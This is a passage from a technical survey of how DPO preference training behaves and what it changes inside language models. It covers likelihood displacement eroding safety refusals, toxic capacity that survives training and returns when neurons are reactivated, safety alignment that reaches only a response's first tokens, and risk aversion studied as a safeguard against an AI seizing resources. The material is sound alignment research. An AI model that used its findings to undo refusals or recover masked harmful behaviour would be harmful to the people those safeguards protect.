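DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the training is meant to make it refuse more. One experiment used Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. If only one response was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred; otherwise, a reward model picked between the two. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. *A Zeroth-Order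 Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts one case in which Gemma at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training.

On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble a preference for "No" over "Never". In learning to move away from one refusal, the model largely learns to move away from refusing. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the reward model favouring the less firm refusal.

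Razin and colleagues don't suggest that this happens in most DPO training. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, so displacement is probably often harmless in those cases. Harm is easy to see in a refusal experiment because every response either complies or does not. With ordinary requests, it is much harder to tell whether probability has shifted to worse responses.

Pairs can also interfere with each other. When Kim and colleagues took a gradient step on a batch instead of a single pair, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute part of this to responses in different pairs having similar meanings, so making one pair's rejected response less likely does the same to another pair's chosen response.

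### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism operates even when a network can set every token's score freely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls it the squeezing effect. When training pushes one token down, the gradient raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The score of a token with probability 0.80 therefore rises twenty times as much as that of a token with probability 0.04.

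Here is a single large step on four tokens, first pushing down the least likely one and then, from the same starting point, the most likely one:

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Although D already had almost no probability, pushing it down cuts the probabilities of B and C nearly in half and moves what they lose to A, whereas pushing down A makes every alternative more likely.

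Rejected responses from other models or people often contain tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, so off-policy DPO resembles the case in the third column. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are already "easy" to reject.

Squeezing cannot explain the one-word experiments, because the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position and the boosts proportional to probability cancel. In longer responses, however, the two texts diverge after a few words, and DPO then pushes down the rejected tokens at positions where the chosen response provides no opposing push. Sampling the responses from the model does not prevent every form of displacement. The rejected tokens are then more likely under the model, which should reduce squeezing, but the refusal experiment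 used such on-policy pairs and the damage was severe.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and several kinds of unrelated text all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in each chosen response. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model had become far more confident in its top-ranked tokens, whether or not labellers would have liked them. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

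In the same experiment, however, the probability of paraphrased chosen responses fell more slowly than that of paraphrased rejected ones. The models had therefore learned something about the difference between chosen and rejected responses beyond their exact wording.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) separates three patterns that often occur together: both responses in a pair become less likely, probability concentrates on a few high-confidence outputs, and already unlikely text becomes drastically less likely. The problem also arises outside direct methods. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the model's own samples, and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

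### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove pairs whose two responses are similar. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback, though, and they did not test whether filtering helps with general instructions. Using human-labelled responses from a varied set of models also prevented both displacement and the loss of refusals.

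A developer who wants to keep the data can instead add an SFT term to the loss, which directly penalises a low probability for the chosen response. In the opening example, this term would rise from 2.30 to 3.00 as the chosen response's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05. If the two terms had equal weight, this increase would far outweigh the improvement in DPO's loss. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

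Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive (DPOP), from 2024, penalises the chosen response only when it falls below its starting probability:

−log σ( m − βλ × max(0, log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_w | x))) )

Here m is the difference in implicit reward, as before, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 10, the change in the opening example would raise the loss from 0.69 to 0.86. Once the chosen response is back at its starting probability, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as DPO's, whereas an SFT term keeps training the model towards the dataset's text. Neither method controls which responses gain the probability that the rejected response loses.

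C2-DPO ties the two responses together. Asadi and colleagues add this penalty to DPO's loss:

λ × [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) + log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ]²

The penalty is zero only if the chosen response's log probability rises by as much as the rejected one's falls. To reach the same loss of 0.52 with zero penalty, the chosen response in the opening example would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.71 while the rejected one fell to 0.014. Asadi and colleagues prove that if this constraint holds exactly and the policy fits the labels, every chosen response gains probability and every rejected one loses it. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

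That guarantee also rules out displacement that should happen. In the three-response example, the best policy makes both A and C less likely, so C2-DPO would penalise it. DPOP and the SFT term have the same bias. As with ORPO, this matters most when both responses are mediocre and only the contrast between them is useful.

Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before starting DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely enough that lowering their probability causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more often than it won against a model trained with ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, but after six passes these figures fell to 67% and 54%.

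In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) change the optimiser but not the loss or data. In a simplified model, they show that training to make responses less likely causes errors to grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation counteracts this by nudging the weights in the direction that increases the loss, computing the gradient there, and applying that gradient to the original weights. Doing this for the whole network nearly doubles the computation per step, so they nudge only the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to training time. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the chosen responses became more likely than under ordinary training, and the model's top choices stopped becoming more likely.

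The improvements in quality were modest. Mistral 7B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, and its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1% to 13.9%. Luo and colleagues tried three sizes of nudge, so their method had more chances to score well than plain DPO did. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the smallest nudge lowered the win rate against the SFT model.

They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma 2B IT, this time keeping the half of the pairs with the lowest CHES scores:

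| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO, CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO, both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Combining the two methods worked best, which makes sense because one changes the data and the other changes the optimiser. But the test percentages are all consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, so DPO's drop on that set is one prompt, and the sharpness-aware model's lead over the untrained model is two prompts. The drop on the training prompts is also much smaller than the 26 points that Razin and colleagues found with the same model. This may be because Luo and colleagues trained more lightly, for a single pass at a low learning rate, in which case training less is the first thing to try.

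Other proposals from 2026 modify the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other measures of distance. *ACPO* (2026) works with vision-language models, where the chosen response's implicit reward under DPO rose at first but fell markedly after 1,000 steps. ACPO restrains the two responses unequally, so that the rejected one undergoes most of the change and the chosen one stays steady.

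### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO's win rates can rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In their 2024 scaling study, Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with IPO and with SLiC, the loss behind SLiC-HF, at all three model sizes they tested.

Displacement helps to explain how this can happen. DPO learns its implicit reward from a limited set of pairs, and training can keep widening the margin on those pairs long after the model has learned everything useful from them. Each further step also shifts probability among responses that no labeller has compared. IPO's fixed target limits the margin but not these shifts, which may be why IPO was also affected.

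Distance from the reference model is more a symptom than a cause. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) updates the reference model during training, which lets the policy move further from the original model. Even at the same KL divergence from the original, these policies scored better than those trained with a frozen reference. DPO's win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 8.4% with Pythia 6.9B, and Llama 3 gained 9.5 points on general instructions. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the strength of the penalty for each pair and reports an even better trade-off between performance and KL divergence. *AlphaDPO* (2024) varies the target margin instead, and beat SimPO without moving further from the starting model.

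Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that raising the chosen response's probability too far can also lead to over-optimisation. They recommend watching the model's few most likely next tokens for two warning signs. If the probabilities of those tokens become less even, the model is concentrating too much probability on a single continuation, as squeezing predicts. If their combined probability falls, the model is spreading probability over tokens that were previously unlikely. A developer can check both signs from the model's output probabilities, without human raters.

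Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test models above 6.9 billion parameters, and much of the later research uses old or small models. Even the 2026 experiments described here used GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. The best evidence from a recent model is the collapse of Olmo 3 7B at a very low β. Dutulescu and colleagues avoided this collapse by reducing the penalty on useful tokens in rejected responses. The collapse suggests that newer models remain vulnerable, at least under aggressive settings, although Olmo 3's developers used DPO successfully on pairs with a strong contrast.

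## What changes inside the network

If a model writes fewer insults after DPO, training may have erased the components that produced them, routed activity around those components, or changed when they are active. The outputs alone don't show which of these happened. The difference matters because a component that remains after training can become active again.

### Activations, neurons and directions

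A language model keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token it processes. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds its output vector multiplied by that number. Activations vary with the prompt, but output vectors are weights, so only training changes them.

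A linear direction is a vector in the same space as the residual stream. Some directions correspond to a property of the text, such as toxicity, and adding one of these vectors to the stream gives the output more of that property. Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to change the activations to show that the model uses it.

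### The toxicity case study

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies how DPO makes a model less toxic. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium (only 355 million parameters) and analysed Llama 2 7B more briefly. They trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 online comments and picked out the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one neuron's output vector from GPT-2's last layer cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector affects what the model writes.

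They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between each parameter vector before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. The toxic neurons kept their output vectors but became less active. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, out of the region that activates the toxic neurons. In Llama 2, whose neurons have gates that can block them, DPO reduced toxicity partly by closing the toxic neurons' gates.

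To check this account, Lee and colleagues reactivated a few toxic neurons in the trained models, without retraining. GPT-2's toxicity returned to its original level of 0.458. Llama 2's rose from 0.138 to at most 0.244, about halfway back to its original 0.359. DPO had therefore left the capacity for toxic text in place, at least in GPT-2. But the test does not prove that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by quieting these neurons, because turning up a few neurons can make a model toxic even if most of the earlier reduction came from other changes.

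Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights changed so little because of the KL penalty. A low learning rate could explain it equally well, since Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, which has no reference model, also stays near its starting point. The training data may also have made the result look cleaner than it would with human labels. The researchers used their own probe to steer GPT-2 into writing the toxic continuations, so the two responses in each pair differed along the same direction the study later examined.

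### Many small shifts

Later work measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a workshop paper, put the neurons' share at 31.8%. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found smaller shares in four models. They used activation patching, running the original model with selected neurons set to their average activation after DPO. If those neurons explain the whole effect, toxicity should fall as much as it does with DPO.

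| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The explanation based on GPT-2 therefore fits even an 8-billion-parameter model poorly, which is a reason for caution about extending any of these findings to much larger models.

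The four groups in the last column are defined by whether a neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. Together they contain every neuron whose activation DPO shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity, which is 52% to 58% of all neurons. The remaining neurons contributed more to toxicity than before, so DPO's net effect on toxicity is the small difference between two large opposing sums.

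Patching the groups produced at least 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in every model, so small shifts across many neurons are enough to cause most of it. Patching sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did, which is not very surprising because the groups exclude every neuron that shifted towards toxicity. It is unclear whether the groups are real parts of the network, because when Yang, Sondej and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions instead of one, many neurons counted as toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another.

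The researchers also imitated DPO without training. Changing the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, in the direction that reduces toxicity, lowered its toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, though the generated text matched Wikipedia somewhat less well. They infer that harmful capabilities are only thinly masked and that a small disruption anywhere in the network might expose them. The first claim fits the evidence, but they did not test the second.

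### How simple the overall shift is

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO makes small shifts across every neuron that add up to the same movement on every prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, recorded how its last-layer activations changed on prompts outside the training data, and averaged the changes into one vector. For most prompts, the change had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average, which means that 85% to 92% of its squared length lay along the common direction.

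Moving the original model's activations along a preference direction made its responses more like those people prefer, but moving them too far made the responses less relevant to the prompt. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model nearly restored the original behaviour. One direction can therefore account for much of the change in behaviour on these prompts. Without the same measurements on an SFT model, though, we cannot tell whether the pattern is specific to DPO. A shared change in style could also produce a common shift.

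The mathematical argument for a fixed shift is weaker than the measurements. It relies on the last-layer step in the "No" and "Never" example. The direction of that step depends on which two tokens are compared, so the argument does not explain why the shift should be similar across prompts. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that the link between the probability gap and this direction is exact only for a single next-token comparison, and that treating DPO as a fixed shift relies on a local approximation. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that preference training is equivalent to adding vectors to the activations, but only for one step of gradient descent.

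Low-rank adapters, which many developers use for training, can also impose a simple shift because they restrict each weight update to a few directions. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, in a simplified attention model, that when the updates to the matrices that write into the residual stream are rank-one, every resulting shift lies along a single direction. A low-dimensional change in a model trained with adapters would therefore be weak evidence about the DPO loss, since the adapters could have caused it.

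Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models "how to behave, not what to believe". But their experiments do not measure beliefs, and a simple shift in the last layer does not rule out more complicated changes in earlier layers. They found the shift most concentrated in the upper layers, whereas a LessWrong post, *alignment may be localized a short and albeitly limited*, located the effect of preference tuning mostly in the middle layers. The post describes its evidence as limited.

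Other measurements suggest that DPO does rearrange some internal features. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, DPO rotated features that the original and trained models shared, and made it harder for a linear probe to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. PPO and SimPO largely preserved this separation, while KTO improved it. The effects varied between model families, and MT-Bench scores barely changed after DPO, rising from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. Because probes read a model's activations without changing them, we cannot tell whether the weaker separation affects behaviour.

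Preference training may also act on features that its developers did not intend to change. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and trained a small adapter to turn interpretable features up or down. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with those for concepts such as honesty. This suggests that preference data reward style and formatting, which is consistent with the runaway headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. However, ordinary DPO updates the weights themselves, so it can change the network in ways that the adapter cannot.

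### The context-grounding audit

Models can ignore a document in the prompt when it contradicts what they memorised in training. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) examined how training makes models follow the document instead, a behaviour known as context grounding. Unlike in most studies of this kind, they identified the relevant direction before any training, so they could not choose it to fit the result.

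Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B in nine ways. Five used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The main test used 1,089 questions that the starting model had answered correctly from memory, each paired with a text that gave a different answer. Of the starting model's responses that clearly followed either memory or the text, 55.8% followed the text.

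| Training | Gain in following the text (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, five versions | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| SFT without conflicting texts | 2.5 |
| SFT on a mixture | 4.4 |
| SFT mostly on conflicting texts | 6.2 |
| DPO | 8.7 |

DPO did far better on questions like those in its training data, raising the rate from 36–59% to 94–98% in five Qwen, Llama and Phi models with up to 7 billion parameters.

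The comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning is unfair because DPO trained on pairs that directly rewarded following the text, while four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions without conflicts. About 61% of the questions in GRPO's training data also gave no learning signal because all the sampled answers earned the same reward.

Gupta and Gupta disabled each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most. Seven of the eight were the same before and after DPO, and in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen all eight were. The model used none of these heads on a task that required answering from memory. They also computed a grounding direction by comparing the starting model's average activations when it followed the text with those when it followed its memory. This direction barely changed during DPO, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.968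 to the original at every checkpoint. The model's behaviour changed quickly, however, with about 90% of the gain arriving in the first fifth of training.

For the interventions, the researchers used a stricter measure, the share of all test questions on which the model followed only the text. Adding the grounding direction to the starting model raised this share from 46.7% to 56.9%, while random directions of the same size had no such effect. DPO reached 75.9% on the same 137 questions, so the direction alone reproduced 35% of its gain. Adding more of the direction reproduced 40%, but changed the model's other predictions by more than the researchers' limit.

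Subtracting the direction from the DPO model lowered its rate of grounded answers to 42.5%, while subtracting a random direction gave 70.1%. The trained behaviour therefore depends on a direction that existed before training. But 42.5% is below the starting model's rate, so the subtraction also removed some grounding that DPO had not added. It also left more answers that followed neither source clearly. The size of the drop therefore does not measure how much of DPO's gain depends on this direction.

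The remaining 65% of the gain was not directly reproduced. Some of it may come from new computation, since a stable direction and a stable set of heads do not rule out changes elsewhere in the network. The "pre-existing" machinery was also found in a model that had already been instruction-tuned, and that tuning could have built it. The subtraction worked in larger Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, but in Llama it worked at layer 15 and had almost no effect at layer 21. A null result from one layer of a much larger model would therefore be weak evidence that the subtraction does not work in that model.

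### How deep the change goes in a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in a response the change appears, whereas the studies above cover which parts of the network change. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared how a base model and its safety-trained version predicted each successive token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

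When researchers began a base model's response with a short refusal, such as "I cannot", the model usually continued it as a refusal. Depending on the wording, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Training can therefore make a model look much safer just by changing how its responses begin. A new opening is enough to produce most of the effect, but the experiment does not rule out that safety training also changes other things.

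RLHF, not DPO, produced both of these safety-trained models. DPO could in principle affect later tokens more, because its loss also lowers the probability of late tokens in rejected responses. But once the model separates the two responses by their opening words, DPO gives the pair less weight and later tokens receive little further training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also proves, under its assumptions, that late tokens contribute little to the gradient in both SFT and DPO, because a base model already tends to continue a response in the way it began. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a related argument that also covers RLHF.

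The pattern extends beyond safety. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that models trained with DPO on only the early part of each response did about as well as, or better than, models trained on full responses. The paper warns that this result may reflect the metrics more than real quality.

How far into a response DPO's effect reaches also depends on how developers present the data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Compared with standard DPO, training in stages roughly tripled the total suppression in all three models tested. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with staged training, on the paper's scale. Standard DPO still had some effect on those later tokens, so "a few tokens deep" describes where most of the change lies.

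Qi and colleagues extended the change further into the response by training on responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early in the response, but has the model write an explicit assessment and decision before it answers. The divergence from the untrained model spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

Even where the divergence is small late in a response, the model's activations can still indicate whether the response is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, at various points in a response, the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and probed the activations there. Harmful and harmless responses were easier to tell apart when the marker came later in the response. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens the model had just written, which are the ones it continues from.

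## What the choice of training procedure does to the learned tendency

Studies of a network's internals mostly compare one model before and after DPO, so they don't show whether another procedure would have produced the same tendency. Testing this requires training the same model towards the same tendency in several ways. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 do this for political stances, attitudes to risk and cultural values. None of them changes only the algorithm, so interpreting their results requires knowing what each one held constant.

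### Political stances after SFT and ordinary preference data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on contested questions during training. They started from base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). Their test has 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

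Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training phase. Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before this probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. If the average probability of a pro-immigration stance rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and nearly all of the rise happens in the first tenth of the phase, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is about 0.1.

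SFT moved stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. When the smaller Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and were close to their peak after 9% of training. When it was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, neutral answers rose by 1 point and supportive answers by 15. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so probably nobody chose these stances. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals that came from GPT-3.5.

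The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's dialogue data with PPO, DPO and SimPO. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. That is fair for DPO, whose largest shift on the three topics they tabulate for UltraFeedback was 13 points. It is less fair for SimPO and PPO, which raised support for climate action by 27 and 20 points. Both increases were larger than the one SFT on Alpaca had produced on immigration.

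They argue that the shifts are small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets express nearly the same values and differ mainly in length, tone and style. This fits Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's ideal policy, under which the labels do not directly cause DPO to change a stance that is equally common among chosen and rejected responses.

### Pairs that disagree about values

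To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. One version of the dataset labels the supportive response as chosen, and the other reverses the labels. PPO, DPO and SimPO used the same pairs, starting models, batch size and number of passes. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed, in percentage points averaged over the 11 topics:

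| Starting model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SFT on WildChat | support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SFT on WildChat | oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on Alpaca | support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on Alpaca | oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

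DPO can change a model's values a great deal when the preference pairs contrast those values. In the WildChat models, PPO barely changed the stances learned during SFT. In the same models, SimPO shifted stances less than DPO did, and hardly at all towards opposition.

Bhatia and colleagues credit PPO's stability to its KL penalty. In the last row, however, PPO moved the Alpaca-trained Llama further towards opposition than DPO did, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. PPO may instead be stable because a model that mostly stays neutral samples few opinionated answers for it to reinforce. PPO's stability depends on the SFT data, although the evidence for this comes from a single Alpaca-trained model, because the paper's table for the Qwen version repeats the Llama magnitudes exactly, presumably by mistake.

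The size of DPO's lead is also uncertain, because its learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, and ten times the rate in the original DPO experiments. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller shifts to its target margin, arguing that the training signal fades once the chosen response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. If the margin limited the shifts, changing it should have changed their size, but they tried a wide range of margins and found little effect. SimPO's lower learning rate explains the small shifts at least as well.

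They also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already favours but only partly instils one it rarely takes. They say this is because the gradient is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen response likely. But the weight in DPO's gradient starts at one half for every pair, whatever the reference model's probabilities. A simpler explanation is that training multiplies odds. If it multiplies the odds of a stance by 20, a stance that starts at 30% ends at 90%, while one that starts at 2% reaches only 29%. The RLHF optimum also multiplies odds. The pattern is not general, either. The WildChat-trained Llama moved slightly more towards opposition than towards support, and its opposition to abortion rose by 90 points.

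Their account of β in DPO is the opposite of the standard one. They correctly say that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model in PPO, but they say that a smaller β does this in DPO, and that their own runs at several settings confirm it. In DPO's objective, as in RLHF's, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A smaller β can still reduce movement in practice by making the training updates smaller, as Kruzhilov found, but a developer who relies on this to protect the model's existing values could get the opposite result with more training or a higher learning rate.

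### Risk aversion from small gambles to enormous ones

A model's stance is visible in a single answer. A tendency such as risk aversion also varies in strength, and a model can learn it too strongly.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) study risk aversion as a safeguard in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. A sufficiently risk-averse AI system with harmful goals might prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating with people to a small chance of seizing vast resources. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, so the tendency has to carry over to huge ones. Their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, measures whether it does.

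The target is an agent that values a gain of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

and picks the option with the highest average value. A coin flip for $100 is worth 0.5 × (−0.37) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.68 to this agent, the same as a certain $38. It therefore takes a sure $40 over the coin flip, although the flip pays $50 on average. But it also takes a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5, so always choosing the safe option would be wrong.

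Before training, Qwen3-8B picked the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. After low-stakes training, it did so about 70% of the time with SFT, 52% with DPO and 39% with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Tie training, a variant of SFT that includes questions with several equally good options, also reached about 70%. Four other models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, showed similar effects.

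Zhang and colleagues describe this as partial generalisation across 98 orders of magnitude. The leap is smaller than it sounds, because the target function gives almost the same value to every gain above a few hundred dollars. At high stakes, the right choice is therefore roughly the option most likely to yield a sizeable gain, and a model that has learned this rule can apply it however large the numbers are. Even so, the best models chose wrongly about 30% of the time, which the researchers say is too often for a reliable safeguard.

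The conference's abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat different figures of 65% for SFT, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO. The gap between SFT and DPO is almost the same in both versions, at 18 or 19 points. The steering results are less settled, since this abstract reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen.

The gap does not show that SFT is the better algorithm for this purpose, because SFT used 1,000 worked answers and DPO used 600 pairs. With the released settings, that comes to 250 updates for SFT and about 113 for DPO.

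### The same recipes on newer models

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SFT, tie-training and DPO recipes on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It compared these recipes with constitutional distillation, a form of character training that teaches a general description of the desired character instead of answers to gambles.

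The description, or constitution, is a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the utility function. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the constitution in its prompt. Another copy, the student, does not. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes four responses to each of 32 open-ended prompts, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one.
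2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
3. The update makes a token less likely if the student favoured it more than the teacher did, and more likely in the opposite case.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the log ratio is 1.39 and the student's probability should fall. Training therefore reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher, and the student learns to respond as if the constitution were in its prompt. The method needs no preference labels and, unlike the DPO recipe, is on-policy. The training run is also far larger than the DPO one, with 64,000 sampled responses over 500 steps.

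The table shows how often each model chose the target option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Tie training | DPO | Constitution, average of 12 | Constitution, best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 69% | 52% | 47% | 49% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 19% | 16% | 43% | 32% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 66% | 59% | 11% | 77% | 86% |
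| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 47% | 89% | 13% | 69% | 91% |

The ranking of the training procedures depends on the model. DPO stayed within three points of the untrained rate on three of the four models, but on the larger Qwen it beat every other method, including the best constitution. SFT gained 56 points on the smaller Gemma and nothing on the larger Qwen. Testing only one model could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which procedure works.

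Some of these differences may come from formatting. The SFT and DPO data for the Qwen models put the reasoning in a separate thinking channel, which the tests switched off, while the Gemma versions had no such channel. This may have made SFT less effective on the larger Qwen, though the smaller one learned anyway. Each baseline is a single run, so comparing it with the average of the 12 constitutions is fairer than comparing it with the best one.

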